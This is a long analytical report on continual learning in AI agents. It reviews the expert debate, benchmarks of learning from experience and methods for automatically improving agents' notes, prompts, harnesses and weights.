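Even a cheap update needs testing, because a change in the weights can affect any of the model's behavior. If the shop tested a new version every night on 430 cases, enough to detect a doubling of its failures, it would do 12,900 test runs a month, more than its number of real refunds. Updates also complicate safety testing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a base model that doesn't change.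 A single bad lesson is also hard to remove from the weights. Anyone can delete a bad note, but restoring last week's weights would also remove the good lessons learned since.

Finally, the shop would lose an adapter, like any other fine-tuning, when the provider retired the base model. Notes can also become less useful after an upgrade, but the shop can read and correct them. Some startups still think this knowledge belongs in the weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of one, Engram, describe putting a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee would.

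### What employees bring

People learn much of their work without written rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognizing a face without being able to explain how. Patel makes a similar point about agents by imagining saxophone lessons in which each student leaves after making a mistake, and the next has only written notes about what went wrong. However good the notes become, no beginner will play well on the first attempt.

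The comparison is less convincing for refunds because a language model, unlike a beginner who has never played a note, can already read a policy, compare dates and write a polite email. It applies better to judgments that even experienced staff struggle to explain, such as how much leeway to give a loyal customer who missed the return deadline by two days.

Employees also learn from each other. For *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr studied technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. The company's manuals prescribed diagnostic steps, but the technicians dealt with unfamiliar faults largely by telling each other stories about earlier repairs. Xerox later built a database where technicians shared tips that colleagues had checked, so some of this knowledge could be written down with effort. Agents can ask for help too, but someone has to be available to answer, and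 the answer can get lost in the same five ways as the gift card rule.

An employee may also notice that a rule no longer serves its purpose. The organizational theorist Chris Argyris called this double-loop learning. A thermostat correcting the temperature is an example of single-loop learning, while double-loop learning would mean questioning the setting. Suppose the shop starts to verify everyone who buys a gift card, and the fraud stops. A clerk who has spent a month refusing annoyed customers might suggest dropping the rule behind those refusals. A capable model could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but each run of the refund agent handles one customer, so someone would have to set up a review that gives the model the month's refusals together. Argyris found that organizations are often bad at double-loop learning too, partly because employees don't mention problems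 they know their managers would rather not hear about.

People can learn a lot from a single case. Neuroscientists attribute this partly to the hippocampus, which stores a new experience quickly, while the neocortex changes more slowly. A language model can also generalize from one example while that example is in its context. If the prompt explains the fraud, the model may well handle the kettle bought with a gift card as sensibly as the clerk did. But Lampinen points out that human memory works across overlapping timescales, from less than a second to a lifetime, whereas language models have an artificial boundary between the current context and the weights. People also build on what they have learned, so a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. Lampinen thinks language models remain weakest at this kind of cumulative learning.

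Staff have their own disadvantages. A new clerk needs training, forgets rules that seldom come up, and may leave just as the training starts to pay off. A correction also reaches only the people who hear it, so in a shop with 20 clerks, the supervisor has to tell all 20 and, later, each replacement. The shop has to correct an agent only once, and it can easily copy the note to a new branch. For a rule that fits in a sentence, that may outweigh all of the clerk's advantages.

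### The dispute over continual learning

AI companies and researchers disagree about how much agents are held back by their lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience. In June 2025, Patel called it "a huge huge problem". Patel had spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools for Patel's podcast, to do tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who started with similar flaws would have improved with feedback, but the model did not, however much it was given. Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast several months later that continual learning was a major bottleneck.

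Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that this was a systems problem rather than a learning problem. He argued that hardly anyone had given a model all the relevant records of their job in a form it could use. His entire newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which some context windows could already hold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context. He described in-context learning as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than learning on the job, and said a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel answered that programming is unusual because much of what a programmer needs to know is in the code itself. Both could be right about different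 jobs. Most of a refund department's knowledge is also in text, such as policies, orders and emails, so its work is probably closer to programming than to video editing.

In a reply below Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that other weaknesses limited agents more on most useful tasks. In software engineering, agents couldn't yet match a human who had three hours, mainly because they were confused or bad at acting over many steps. He thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had made this easy to use. Models were also worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn from, but he considered these differences of degree and thought both were shrinking.

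Progress since then supports Greenblatt and Amodei on programming. METR's 50% horizon grew about twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, and neither model learned on the job. But METR's tasks require no knowledge of a particular employer, so they don't test what Patel's editors learned over six months about an audience and a host.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also notes that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argues that this would make little sense if models were about to learn like people. Amodei thinks training skills in advance could substitute for such learning, because every copy of a model has a skill once the company has trained it in. The companies' spending fits either view, since practice environments are worth buying even for a product that will sell for only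 a year or two.

In the February interview, Patel argued that businesses would hire agents eagerly if the agents could do the work. An agent can read a company's message archive in minutes and share what it finds with every other copy, yet employers still pay people about $50 trillion a year in wages. Amodei replied that even Claude Code, which is easy to set up, has to go through legal review, security checks and budget decisions at a large company. We can't tell from total wages which explanation matters more.

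### Where the predictions stand in December 2026

| Who | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | Open |
| A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replying to Patel | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Lambert, 2025 | Better management of personal context in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027 | First part largely right, second part open |
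| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "good chance" of a solution within a year or two | Open until February 2028 |

Douglas's prediction has less than four weeks left. No leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights for each customer as it works. In August, Patel still wrote about continual learning as a future development. Gradient Flow describes it as arriving in pieces, with memories and revised instructions already in use, while concerns about privacy, forgetting and testing hold back routine weight updates. In *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, even the best agent passed fewer than half of the levels. That result is hard to call satisfying, though Douglas could argue that good notes count as a solution.

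In 2025 Amodei said, without giving a deadline, that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed. The later forecast has a deadline, but people may disagree about whether it has come true. One route Amodei described is a longer context window. An agent with a large enough window could read six months of refunds and corrections before each decision, and a customer might not be able to tell it from an agent that had learned on the job. Amodei considers lengthening the window an engineering problem. Patel objected that windows had hardly grown in about two years and that users report worse results when they fill them.

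Patel and Sutskever were right that the problem would outlast 2025, but it has held agents back less than Patel's essay implied. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen sharply since then, even though the problem remains unsolved. But the index uses freelance projects, which suit a worker who starts with no knowledge of the client. On Epoch AI's own daily work, the leading models still fell short of an employee. That is consistent with Patel's view, but the test didn't separate a failure to learn from other weaknesses, so it can't settle the dispute with Greenblatt.

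## What tests of learning from experience show

Suppose a shop's refund agent keeps notes and gets 80% of requests right in its first week and 85% in its second. The notes may have helped, but the second week's requests may have been easier, or the agent may have been lucky. Even if the agent did improve, it may have learned little about the shop. The model learned a lot about refunds in training, and a note telling it to check the return period might only have prompted it to use that knowledge.

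Researchers can rule out prior knowledge by inventing rules that no model could have seen in training, or by linking tasks so that later ones depend on earlier ones. They also need a control, in which the same agent does the same tasks without its memory, but few tests both include this control and rule out prior knowledge.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose rules are new or contrary to common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. In another, the player picks dishes for a king and has to work out his tastes from what he refuses. The player sees a goal and a list of possible actions, chooses one, and reads the result. At the end of the episode the player gets a score, and the game starts again. Ten games repeat exactly, while the other ten change the characters,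 objects or layout but keep the underlying rule.

Each agent played the five hardest games for ten episodes and the others for five, and repeated the whole exercise three times with no memory of the earlier trials. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible score in 14 of the games and less certain in the rest. The five hardest games count for half of the total. The peak is the highest score in a trial, averaged over the three trials. The learning gain is

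gain = average of the last k scores − average of the first k scores

where k is 2 in the short games and 3 in the long ones.

The researchers ran 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
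| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Top three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 without memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

An agent can reach a high peak score without learning, because several attempts give it several chances at a good result. Opus 5 without memory averaged 36.6 but peaked at 53.4. The gain is better evidence of learning. It was slightly negative for Opus 5 without memory and above 20 points for the strongest agents that kept a record of earlier episodes. Among the 11 models in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most.

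The harness again made a large difference. Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex. Their gains were also 6 to 8 points larger in Claude Code and Codex. Li and colleagues attribute this to the companies training models in their own harnesses.

### How the students compare

Li and colleagues correctly report that the top human players reached higher peaks than any agent, but the comparison favors the humans. The top human score of 84.3 combines the results of the best student in each of 20 games, chosen afterward by peak score, so no single person necessarily played that well. An agent whose three trials peak at 40, 60 and 80 gets a 60, while the top human score is the best of 21 to 30 people. The human score is still only 2.5 points above the score for Opus 5 in Claude Code, which is about as much as chance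 could move the agent's score.

Choosing players by their highest scores also mixes learning with luck and prior skill. In a game about chemical reactions, the selected student got a perfect score in the first episode, so the score could not improve.

The average over all students, given in an appendix, leads to a very different conclusion. The students' average peak was 43.6, below that of every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini. Their gain of 10.4 points was about the same as Gemini 3.7 Flash's (+10.7) and less than half of Opus 5.5's. This comparison may be unfair to the students. Only the highest scores earned a bonus, so some students may not have tried very hard, and the selection rules suggest that some finished only one episode. They also weren't allowed to write code, though agents in OpenCode could.

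Code mattered most in a game about predicting the output of an unknown machine. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a program to find the machine's hidden rule and used algebra to check that no other rule fitted the data. The two best students tested the machine heavily at first and then almost stopped. One made 40 test actions in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. They may have grown tired or felt confident that they understood the machine. But the best students beat Opus 5.5 at making gems and at a game about spreading gossip, where a good score depends on finding a new strategy.

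The researchers argue that humans explore more than agents, based on two measures from the ten games that repeat exactly. Consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54 for humans and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means the two sequences are identical. When the score fell in one episode, the next episode set a new personal best 33% of the time for humans and 22% of the time for agents.

The first difference seems solid, but the second may be due to chance. Its percentages come from 13 of 39 setbacks for humans and 52 of 238 for agents, and a gap this large would appear more than one time in ten even if the two groups were equally resilient. The human figure also covers only the three students with the highest peaks in each game. Players who set a new best late are more likely to be in that group, so the selection raises the figure. The agent figure combines six ways of running Opus 5,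 including one with no memory and one that ignores failed attempts. It excludes OpenCode and Claude Code, where the same model learned faster.

Even if agents do repeat themselves more, this isn't always a weakness. A refund agent that has found a correct way to handle broken kettles should keep using it, whereas a player who has found a decent recipe for gems should keep experimenting, because a bad episode does no harm.

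### Full records and extracted lessons

Li and colleagues also tested what an agent should keep between episodes. The simplest method adds the complete record of every earlier episode to the prompt. In other methods, a model turns the record into something shorter, such as lessons, routines or a revised prompt. The table shows the learning gain for three models.

| What the agent kept | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
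|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| General reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| A revised prompt and helper code (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Routines from successful episodes (Agent Workflow Memory) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |

All three models improved with full records, and none improved noticeably without memory. This is the study's clearest evidence that agents learn from experience, because the model stays the same within each column and only the memory changes.

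Full records produced the largest gain on average, but the differences between the best methods were small. With Kimi K3, full records led on gain and peak score and tied with EvoTest on average score. With Opus 5, two kinds of extracted lessons produced slightly larger gains than full records, and EvoTest had the highest peak and average scores. Saving only successful routines, which leaves out everything the agent could have learned from failure, was the one method that clearly did badly.

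A lesson drawn from experience can do harm, as one run of the gem-making game shows. Players combine ingredients into gems and gems into more valuable ones, but some combinations produce worthless slag. In this run, Opus 5 with EvoTest combined jade with opal and got slag. EvoTest then revised the prompt to forbid combining any gems of the second or third tier, although the agent had tried only one such pair and at least one of the others would have worked. The agent's score rose from 46 to 83 in the first three episodes and then stayed there.

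With the full record, the agent could have seen that the rule was based on a single failure. The shop's note "No cash refunds" has the same problem, since it left out the gift card. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events it came from, so the agent can go back to them and revise the rule.

The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the example doesn't prove that summaries caused the differences in the table. Keeping the record doesn't always prevent the mistake either. In OpenCode, where the history of earlier episodes stays available, Opus 5 also concluded from one failure that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points in a game where 791 were possible.

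Full records are also expensive. With Opus 5, they used about 3.5 million tokens and cost $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.86 for ReasoningBank. Claude Code did better than either for $0.65 per episode. OpenCode also beat all six methods with Kimi K3 and Opus 5. The researchers think this is because it lets the model decide when to reread its history, run a calculation or check a plan. But GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode, where it peaked at 34.0, than in the simplest setup with no memory, where it peaked at 48.7, so that freedom may help only models that can use it well.

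### Using a learned rule in a new setting

A refund agent rarely sees the same request twice, so it has to learn rules rather than memorize answers. Li and colleagues tested whether agents can do this with the ten games that change between episodes. They ran each game for ten episodes in its usual form and ten with everything held constant, then compared how many points per episode the agents gained.

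Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per episode when nothing changed and 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's gain fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max's didn't fall at all. In the office game, each new boss has different preferences, but objects on the boss's desk show what they are. By the tenth episode of one trial, Opus 5 could work out the preferences from the desks and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 still tested each boss from scratch and scored 67.

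In one run of the game about the king's dinner, GPT-5 Mini learned the wrong thing. In three of the five episodes, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, even though the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. An agent that makes this kind of mistake might approve a refund for a kettle just because the last customer with a kettle got one.

A low score can also hide successful learning. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly worked out which guests could not stay in which rooms, but it planned badly, filling the rooms in order of arrival until no safe room remained for the last guest. The students did not play the unchanged versions of these games, so the study can't show whether people carry rules over better than agents do.

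### Five assignments in the same job

*Continual Learning Exam* tests learning with linked tasks instead of invented rules. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each with five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent lists which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets security approval, and writes a notice for customers who already own the chips. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes and procedures from one ladder to another.

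The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, each in two complete runs. In the first run, agents could submit each assignment once. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. The median improvement across all 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

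The 47.7% understates how well the agent did these jobs, because every level it never reached counts as a failure. The pass rates for each level show how many assignments it tried in the second run.

| Level | Attempted | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| **Total** | **378** | **286** | **76%** |

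Opus 5 passed about three quarters of the assignments it attempted. An agent that learned nothing and had a 76% chance of passing each level would also pass about 47% of all levels. The grading is also strict, because a submission has to meet every requirement on a list that averages 27 items. An agent that met each requirement 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 76% of its assignments.

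For these reasons, the exam mostly measures skill at professional work. Learning probably contributes, but the published results don't show how much. The researchers note that isolating it would require another run in which the agent's memory is reset before every ladder. Even then, the later levels would be hard to interpret, because 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels, and an agent can open a saved file without having learned from it. Pass rates tend to rise at later levels across the 17 systems, which could reflect either learning or selection, since only the agents that did well on a ladder's earlier levels get to try the later ones.

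The effect of feedback is also hard to separate from the effect of a second try. With a second try, Opus 5's pass rate on attempted levels rose from 72% to 76%. It would have risen to about 92% if the second try had been a fresh attempt with the same odds, so most failures seem to have persisted even after the agent learned roughly where it had gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 gained more from the second try, clearing 40.2% of all levels, up from 27.0%.

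No human took the exam, so we don't know how many levels a professional would clear under the same rules. People only wrote the assignments and checked the automatic grader, which agreed with them on 97% of individual requirements. A competent engineer might also miss one of 27 requirements fairly often, so the result doesn't show that agents learn less well than employees. It also predates the newest models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

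### A hundred tasks in a row

The main comparison in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the memory reset that the exam lacks. The study arranges tasks from existing benchmarks into five series of 100, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Each series runs from easier to harder tasks and puts tasks that share skills near each other. After every task, the agent receives feedback and can write or revise "skills", which are stored instructions for later use. In the control, the agent does the same tasks but starts each one with no history and no skills.

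Carrying experience forward raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The average improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16% of the score without experience. Scores improved most in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% correct on questions with one exact answer. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format the test required, because Opus 4.7 got 75% of the same questions right without experience. Employees also have to learn a company's formats, but that is a modest kind of learning.

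The written skills added little. In three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also tested two models that kept the history and feedback but wrote no skills. The average scores, counting only tasks where every version gave a valid answer, were 0.469 with no experience, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. Skills tended to help on tasks with a fixed procedure or one exact answer and to hurt on open-ended ones, where the agent may have followed an old solution too closely. The older GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, perhaps because each skill covered a single case rather than a general rule.

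The setup favored the agents, because a real shop's customers don't arrive in order of difficulty, and the shop can't tell its agent immediately after each refund whether the decision was right.

### When experience makes an agent worse

In January 2026, Fu, Mei and colleagues found the opposite in *The Agent's First Day*. Their test, Trainee-Bench, has an agent act as an intern who must audit transactions, attend meetings on time and ask simulated colleagues for missing information. In the learning experiment, the agent worked through 50 scenarios, received a list of the steps it had missed, and wrote lessons for itself. On "Day 2", it did the same kinds of tasks with different details.

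GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and that of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, fell from 0.36 to 0.33. Both did worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones. GPT-4o dropped from 0.61 to 0.50 on easy tasks and rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on hard ones.

Fu and colleagues explain that an agent often failed at one step on Day 1 and a different step on Day 2, so its lessons didn't apply. On easy tasks it had made few mistakes, and its few lessons may have misled it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested the agent on Day 2 without the lessons. The new details might have made the easy tasks harder, and the changes on hard tasks are small enough to be noise.

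The Trainee-Bench result isn't due only to both models being old, because GPT-4o improved in most fields of ContinualSkillBench. There it had up to 99 earlier tasks to draw on, compared with one day of work in Trainee-Bench, and the two studies used different kinds of memory. A little experience may be worse than none if an agent treats every lesson as a general rule, as the gem-maker did.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o hints written by people for some of the hard tasks, and its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Several rounds of learning from its own experience had added only 0.04. This shows that the agent could carry out a good plan that it had failed to find. Because the hints supplied much of the strategy, the result doesn't show that people would have learned the tasks faster. For an agent like this one, an hour of a supervisor's time would help more than many rounds of unsupervised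 practice.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games described earlier, tests how quickly an agent can learn within a single run. It gives the player no rules and no stated goal. The best models could hardly play in the spring of 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in the harness that preserves its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the same kind of harness in the results published on December 4. The winner of the accompanying competition, whose entries had to run offline, scored 72.56%.

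The benchmark's human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not chosen for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize recorded how many actions each person needed. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't make it easier to beat. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organizers had expected people to remain more efficient, but they now find that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out how a game functions.

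Astra's notes show part of how it learned. It invented a compact notation for each game. In one game, a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a plan for moving colored parts. In a separate setup where it could run programs, it wrote one to find a way through a maze, then extended it when guards and patrols appeared.

In the standard harness, Astra had to give up its earlier reasoning and human players did not, so its score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it couldn't learn the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but not harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard, the 99.9% is a fair result. But the games are short, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, so learning one in an hour doesn't show that someone can learn a job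 in six months.

### Whether agents can adapt as people do

These tests show that agents can learn from experience. In Learn2Play Bench and ContinualSkillBench, the same models did better with a record of earlier attempts than without one. The strongest agents also learned unfamiliar games faster than the typical person who tried them, but the best people still did better where they had to find a new strategy.

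The narrower claim that agents can't grow into a particular job over months, as an employee does, remains untested. The studies closest to real jobs had no human comparison group.

| Test | Rules new to the model | Control without memory | People did the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn2Play Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continual Learning Exam | Partly | No | No |
| ContinualSkillBench | No | Yes | No |
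| Trainee-Bench | Partly | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | No | Yes |

In all five tests, software also tracked the agent's progress, so the agent soon had some sign of whether it was succeeding. Agents at work often lack this feedback. The refund agent that paid seven strangers could have kept a perfect record of all seven cases and learned nothing from them, because every payment had gone through. A new clerk would have had the same problem, but colleagues nearby might have noticed the mistake.

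A shop that wants its agent to learn therefore has to produce the feedback itself, by checking a sample of refunds and recording which were wrong. Someone also has to review the lessons the agent draws, because it can conclude from a single failure that it should avoid everything similar. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the narrower claim, which would give the same three months of requests and corrections to an agent, several new clerks, and a second agent whose memory is wiped every night.

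## How far the re-engineering can be automated

People maintain an agent mostly by reading logs, editing instructions or code, and rerunning tests, and a language model can attempt each of these steps. Researchers have automated this cycle at four levels, letting software change the agent's notes, its prompts, its whole harness, or the model's weights. Changes at the deeper levels can fix more kinds of fault, but they tend to cost more and are harder for a person to check.

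### Notes

A model that keeps rewriting its own notes can ruin them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in an earlier memory system, which had a model rewrite all its notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

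The paper's own method, ACE, keeps lessons as separate entries in a playbook and never rewrites the whole playbook. One model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector studies the run and draws lessons. The Curator turns these into a few new or corrected entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. ACE doesn't test an entry before adding it, so a bad one can mislead the agent until later feedback exposes it.

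On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector was given the correct answers to the training tasks, and to 57.2% when it was given only signs such as whether the code had run. Building the playbook took 357 runs and under three hours. GEPA, a prompt-tuning method, took 1,434 runs and 15 hours and reached only 46.4%. A long playbook makes every later prompt longer, but the discount for recently processed text cut the input cost by 83% in a test with GPT-5.1.

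*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has a model improve the note-keeping procedure itself. This method reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer runs.

### Prompts

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) needs example tasks and a scoring function that can return written feedback, such as an error message, along with the score. It runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks. A model then reads the trajectories and the feedback, works out which instructions were at fault, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate validation set. It repeats this until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best validation score.

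GEPA picks the next prompt to build on from those that score best on at least one validation task, so a version of the shop's prompt that handled gifts unusually well could still be chosen despite a mediocre average score. On four benchmarks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 when the method always refined the prompt with the best average.

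Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO, which trains the model's weights, raised it to 48.9%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0% to 65.2%. The paper reports that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO, but that figure comes from the most favorable benchmark and includes only the runs until GEPA found its best prompt. GEPA's full budget averaged 3,936 runs, about a sixth of GRPO's 24,000, and most of those runs were used to check candidate prompts.

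The method may also help when a team switches models. Prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B, reused unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The team could therefore keep much of the benefit at first and rerun the tuning to get the rest.

### The whole harness

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, let a model edit everything around the agent's model, including its tools, memory and control rules. They divide the harness into components that attach at fixed points, such as before a model call or after a tool call, so the software can replace one without rewriting the others. Each round of improvement has six steps:

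1. The agent attempts every task twice, and the software saves the trajectories and scores.
2. A "Digester" condenses the records into a summary of each failure, the components involved and the evidence. One round on 103 GAIA questions produces about 10 million tokens of records, which it reduces to about 10,000.
3. A "Planner" lists which tasks still fail, what earlier edits tried and which kinds of edit nobody has tried yet.
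4. An "Evolver" writes one or more new versions of the harness. It states what each one changes, and which tasks should improve or get worse.
5. A "Critic" compares these claims with the evidence. It may ask for one revision, then ranks the candidates or rejects them all.
6. Ordinary code makes the final decision. It checks that the statement is complete, that any new code runs, and that the agent still solves every task it solved before. The first candidate to pass replaces the old harness.

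Claude Opus 4.6 played all four roles. For the refunds that went to strangers, the Evolver might first propose the engineer's instruction to pay only when the email addresses match. The code in step 6 would reject that edit because it would make the stored case of the toaster given as a gift fail. In a later round, the Evolver might propose holding the payment instead.

The researchers ran up to 15 rounds on five benchmarks with three models. They started from a fixed harness they assembled from published prompts and tools for each benchmark. The table shows the success rate with that harness and in the best later round.

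| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 83.6% → 94.8% | 76.9% → 97.8% | 53.0% → 97.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 60.0% → 76.0% | 55.0% → 73.0% | 36.0% → 49.0% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 73.8% → 83.5% | 73.8% → 73.8% | 20.3% → 37.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 76.4% → 87.3% | 45.5% → 63.6% | 23.6% → 41.8% |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 89.6% → 95.0% | 76.2% → 90.7% | 93.5% → 94.6% |

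The average gain was 14.5 percentage points, and the weakest model often gained the most. But these scores come from the best round, on the same tasks the system used to choose its edits. *HarnessX* includes no test on new tasks, so the real gain is probably smaller.

The last round could be much worse than the best. Automatic repairs lowered GPT-5.4's score on GAIA from 73.8% with the original human-built harness to 49.5%, even though an edit was accepted only if the agent still solved every task it had solved before. The researchers attribute the drop to their scoring, which passed a task if either of two attempts succeeded. If an edit lowers the agent's chance of solving a task from 95% to 60%, the agent will still succeed at least once in two attempts 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so the check usually misses the damage. Unstable web tools may also have contributed.

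Keeping several harnesses, and sending each task to the one with the best record on similar tasks, prevented the collapse. GPT-5.4 then reached 87.4% and stayed there, using 108 million tokens instead of 144 million. The choice of harness relied on earlier results from the same questions, so this score is also likely to be higher than it would be on new ones. Dividing the work among four roles made little difference to the score. A single Opus session that did all the work in each round reached 86.4%, though it used 14% more tokens.

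A similar system, Self-Harness, raised the score of the model MiniMax M2.5 on a set of command-line tasks from 40.5% to 61.9%, according to TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook*. One rule it added forbids the agent from repeating the same command, much like the loop detection that LangChain's engineers wrote by hand.

### Why HarnessX also trains the model

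A better harness can't help a model that is unable to use it. A small model might receive a good search tool and still write poor queries. Training alone has the opposite problem, since a model can't learn to use a tool that its harness never offers. The HarnessX team therefore reuses the recorded runs to train the model with GRPO, which compares different attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets the weight

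advantage = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its score, μ is the average score for that task and σ is the standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, the successes get +1 and the failures get −1, and training makes the choices in the successful runs more likely. The attempts come from different versions of the harness, so the model learns from different strategies, and the training needs no additional runs.

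With Qwen3.5-9B, adding this training raised the best score from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop. Each gain amounts to about four or five tasks, which could easily be luck. The experiment also didn't test training with a fixed harness, so it doesn't show that both the training and the harness changes were needed. A company that rents a commercial model couldn't train it this way without the provider's help.

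### The weights

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on what its users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its test suites and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

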